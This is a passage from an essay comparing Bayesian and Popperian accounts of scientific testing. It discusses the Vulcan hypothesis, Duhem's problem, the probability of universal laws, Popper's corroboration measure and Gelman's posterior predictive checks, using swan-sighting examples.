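Costa puts the ratio after the searches at 6 × 10¹⁷, though his inputs give about 7 × 10¹⁷. Neither number is believable, because a ratio that large requires practical certainty that the searches would have revealed Vulcan. If there was one chance in a thousand that the searches were worthless for a reason nobody suspected, the ratio falls to about 400,000, which is still enough to eliminate Vulcan for most purposes.

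The top row of the table shows how a defender of Newton could avoid the penalty. He could propose a Vulcan with exactly the mass and orbit that yield 43 seconds, and the fit would be as good as Einstein's. But nobody had any reason apart from Mercury to expect that particular planet, so he should give it a very low prior. If he doesn't, averaging won't penalize his theory. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* connects the old advice to prefer simple hypotheses with Bayesian reasoning in a similar way, but the connection holds only if people don't tailor their priors to the data.

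Popper would at first have allowed the Vulcan hypothesis, because his rule against ad hoc rescue permits an auxiliary assumption that exposes the theory to new tests, and astronomers could look for Vulcan. A Bayesian would have given the hypothesis a lower probability from the start because it was so adjustable. After the searches failed, both would have dropped it.

Costa also claims that his approach resolves Duhem's problem, because it compares packages that each combine a theory with its auxiliary assumptions. The problem remains, because a package can be wrong even when its theory is true. If we eliminate the package of Newton's theory and Vulcan, Newton's theory could still be true with a ring of dust around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, or something nobody has thought of. To find the probability of Newton's theory, we have to add up the probabilities of all the packages that include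 it, and each package needs a prior. Dorling's calculation for the moon already did this with fewer packages.

Arbital gives a better reason to think that Newton's theory won't return. Einstein's success shows that a simple theory can account for Mercury's orbit without Newton's law. Any theory that replaces Einstein's would have to do at least as well on Mercury, so Newton's theory would be at a huge disadvantage against it too. Physicists can therefore be much surer that Newton was wrong than that Einstein was right. Popper held something similar about refuted theories and their successors, but he would not have put it in terms of probability.

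### What did Popper actually deny?

Yudkowsky's verdict on Popper is blunt. He writes that the idea of falsification without confirmation "turns out to be incorrect".

Popper's defenders answer that his critics often attack a view he didn't hold. A 2011 forum post, *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, objects to Yudkowsky's summary of Popper and to Jaynes's remark that Popper had made a career of the doctrine that "theories may not be proved true, only false". The post is right, because Popper had denied since the 1930s that theories can be proved either true or false.

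*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) summarises Popper as holding that we can infer only a theory's falsity from evidence, and that this inference is purely deductive. The summary is accurate, but a reader may easily take "deductive" to mean "certain" and forget that one of the premises is a fallible basic statement.

Popperians can agree with Yudkowsky that falsification is never quite certain. They disagree with him about confirmation, and correcting the misreading of Popper does not resolve that disagreement.

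The forum post also asks how evidence that supports a theory differs from evidence that is merely consistent with it. For Bayesians, evidence is consistent with a theory if it could occur when the theory is true, and supports the theory if it is more probable when the theory is true than when it is false. A falling rock is consistent with both Grek's theory and Thag's, but it supports Grek's over Thag's.

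A Popperian may still say that scientists only ever eliminate theories, but for a Bayesian, eliminating one theory raises the probability of the others, because the probabilities must add up to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is central to Bayesian logic that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Suppose two theories have probabilities of 0.3 each and the remaining 0.4 belongs to the catch-all, which covers every other possibility. If an experimental result eliminates one theory and is equally probable under the other theory and the catch-all, the surviving theory rises to 0.43 and the catch-all to 0.57. The surviving theory has gained support but is still more likely to be false than true. Popper could fairly reply that nobody knows whether the catch-all should start at 0.4 or 0.999.

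### Laws with no probability at all

Popper's claim that universal laws have a probability of zero would, if true, be a much bigger problem. Evidence could neither raise nor lower a law's probability, so a refuted law would be as probable as a well-tested one, and Bayes' theorem could not represent falsification.

The argument from independent predictions assumes its conclusion. A better argument starts from the exactness of laws. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the exponent is exactly 2. If the exponent could be any number between 1 and 3, and we spread our belief evenly over that range, the probability that it is exactly 2 is zero.

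Bayesians can give the exact value a positive prior of its own instead of spreading their belief evenly. To compare the probabilities of his two hypotheses about Uranus, for example, Costa needs a positive prior for the hypothesis of no planet, which sets the planet's effect at exactly zero. The rules of probability permit this but don't require it. So Popper did not show that laws must have zero probability, but Bayesians who give them more are judging that simple laws deserve to be taken seriously.

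Popper's point about content is stronger. A statement cannot be more probable than anything it implies. "All swans are white" cannot be more probable than "all swans in Austria are white", and general relativity cannot be more probable than its prediction about Mercury. So scientists who wanted only high probability would keep the prediction and give up the theory.

This also affects Arbital's argument that scientists can confirm some theories permanently, such as that DNA carries genetic information and that a molecule of carbon dioxide contains one carbon atom and two oxygen atoms. Arbital adds that Newton's exact law was false, but that the planets observed so far do move roughly as it predicts. These claims are safer than a fundamental law partly because they have less content. Popper could accept this and still deny that science aims at safety. But hardly anyone doubts what carbon dioxide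 is made of, and refusing to call the usual answer even probable seems excessive. A Bayesian can firmly believe that answer and also want theories with more content, provided they admit that this wish doesn't come from Bayes' theorem.

In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller tried to prove that probabilistic support is never inductive. Any theory T is equivalent to the combination of "T or E" and "T or not-E". The evidence E implies the first, and they took the second to be the part of T that goes beyond the evidence. E can never make that second part more probable. In the opening swan example, where the probability of seeing a white swan is 0.95, seeing one lowers the probability of "T or not-E" from 0.55 to 0.526, although it raises the probability of T from 0.5 to 0.526. The algebra is correct, but the main reply is that "T or not-E" is a poor choice for the part that goes beyond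 the evidence. "The next swan is white" follows from T and also goes beyond the first observation, which raises its probability from 0.95 to about 0.953. The observation therefore slightly supports a claim about an unobserved swan, which is what most people mean by induction.

### Which assumption has passed the harder tests?

If Popperians reject probabilities for theories, they need another way to decide where to look after a failed prediction. Rowbottom's proposal is to compare how well the theory and its auxiliary assumptions have stood up to tests. Popper had defined a measure of corroboration that can be used for this. It is built from probabilities but is not itself a probability. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, with background knowledge taken for granted, it is

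C(h, e) = [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [P(e | h) − P(e and h) + P(e)].

C is −1 if the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, 0 if the two are unrelated, and close to 1 if the hypothesis implies evidence that was otherwise very improbable.

Suppose the theory that all swans are white has survived ten thousand sightings, all on lakes where everybody already expected white swans, so the whole record had a probability of 0.95 beforehand. If we follow Popper and give the theory a probability of zero, its C is 0.05/1.95, or about 0.03. The warden has correctly named ten birds that are hard to identify, a result that had a probability of only 0.01 before the test, so C for his reliability is about 0.98. When he reports a black swan, his colleagues should therefore be slow to blame his eyesight, even though the theory has the longer record.

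This gives a Popperian something close to a Bayesian prior for the auxiliary assumption, based on tests instead of conviction. Prout's supporters who were 90 per cent sure of his hypothesis would have had to show which difficult tests it had passed. *Duhem's problem revisited* (2020) argues that every solution to Duhem's problem adds information that logic does not supply, and a record of severe tests is a sensible kind to add.

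But the measure still depends on P(e), the probability of the evidence without assuming h. Calculating P(e) requires estimating how probable the evidence would be if h were false, so the problem of the catch-all returns. The measure also leaves out how rare black swans are, a weakness it shares with Mayo's severe tests. And Popper denied that corroboration is any guide to future performance, so he can't infer from the warden's record that the warden is probably right today. The proposal works best as advice about what to test next. If the theory has faced only easy tests and the warden has passed hard ones, his colleagues should visit some unfamiliar lakes before they have his eyesight tested.

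### Refuting your own model

Some statisticians use Bayes' theorem every day and still regard Popper as a good guide. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science* that researchers should try to refute the hypothesis they like.

He contrasts this with a common practice in psychology. A researcher who believes hypothesis A sets up a "null hypothesis" B, usually that there is no effect. When the data contradict B, the researcher claims support for A. Although this refutes a hypothesis, as Popper's method does, it never puts A at risk. Gelman's example is Daryl Bem, a psychologist who believed in extrasensory perception and collected data to refute the hypothesis that it doesn't exist. Even if such data ruled out chance, explanations other than extrasensory perception would remain, as with Mrs Stewart's cards.

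The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out in 1967 that more accurate measurement makes this practice easier. An effect is seldom exactly zero, so with enough data a researcher can nearly always refute the null hypothesis. If the researcher has instead predicted a particular size of effect, better data make a wrong prediction easier to expose. Gelman admits that researchers often begin with ideas too vague to refute and have to look for support first. He thinks they should make an idea precise enough to test once they start to like it.

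Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued that Bayesian inference need not be inductive. They use Bayes' theorem to estimate the unknown quantities inside a model, assuming the model is right. They then test that assumption with a posterior predictive check, which compares data simulated from the fitted model with the real data.

Suppose the wardens have recorded ten birds on each of a hundred evenings, and ten of the thousand birds are black. Their model assumes that every bird has the same unknown chance of being black, whatever the evening. Using Bayes' theorem, they estimate that chance at about 1 per cent. But all ten black birds were recorded on one evening, and when the wardens simulate notebooks from the model, the black birds are scattered over many evenings. Under the model, all ten black birds would be recorded on the same evening in fewer than one in 10²¹ notebooks. The wardens have good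 reason to reject the model and to ask what was unusual about that evening, such as soot or a low sun.

The wardens discovered this without a rival model, whereas Costa says that an improbable observation matters only if a rival makes it more probable. He is partly right. Any particular notebook of a thousand entries is extremely improbable, so a low probability can't be enough to refute a model. The clustering looks suspicious partly because we can easily imagine causes that would produce it. But the wardens can notice the clustering before they have worked out the probability of soot, or even thought of it. The check is therefore useful against faults that nobody has included among the hypotheses, which a Bayesian calculation would otherwise miss.

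The wardens still have to choose what to compare. If they had checked only the total number of black birds, the simulated notebooks would have matched the real one, and they would have kept the model.
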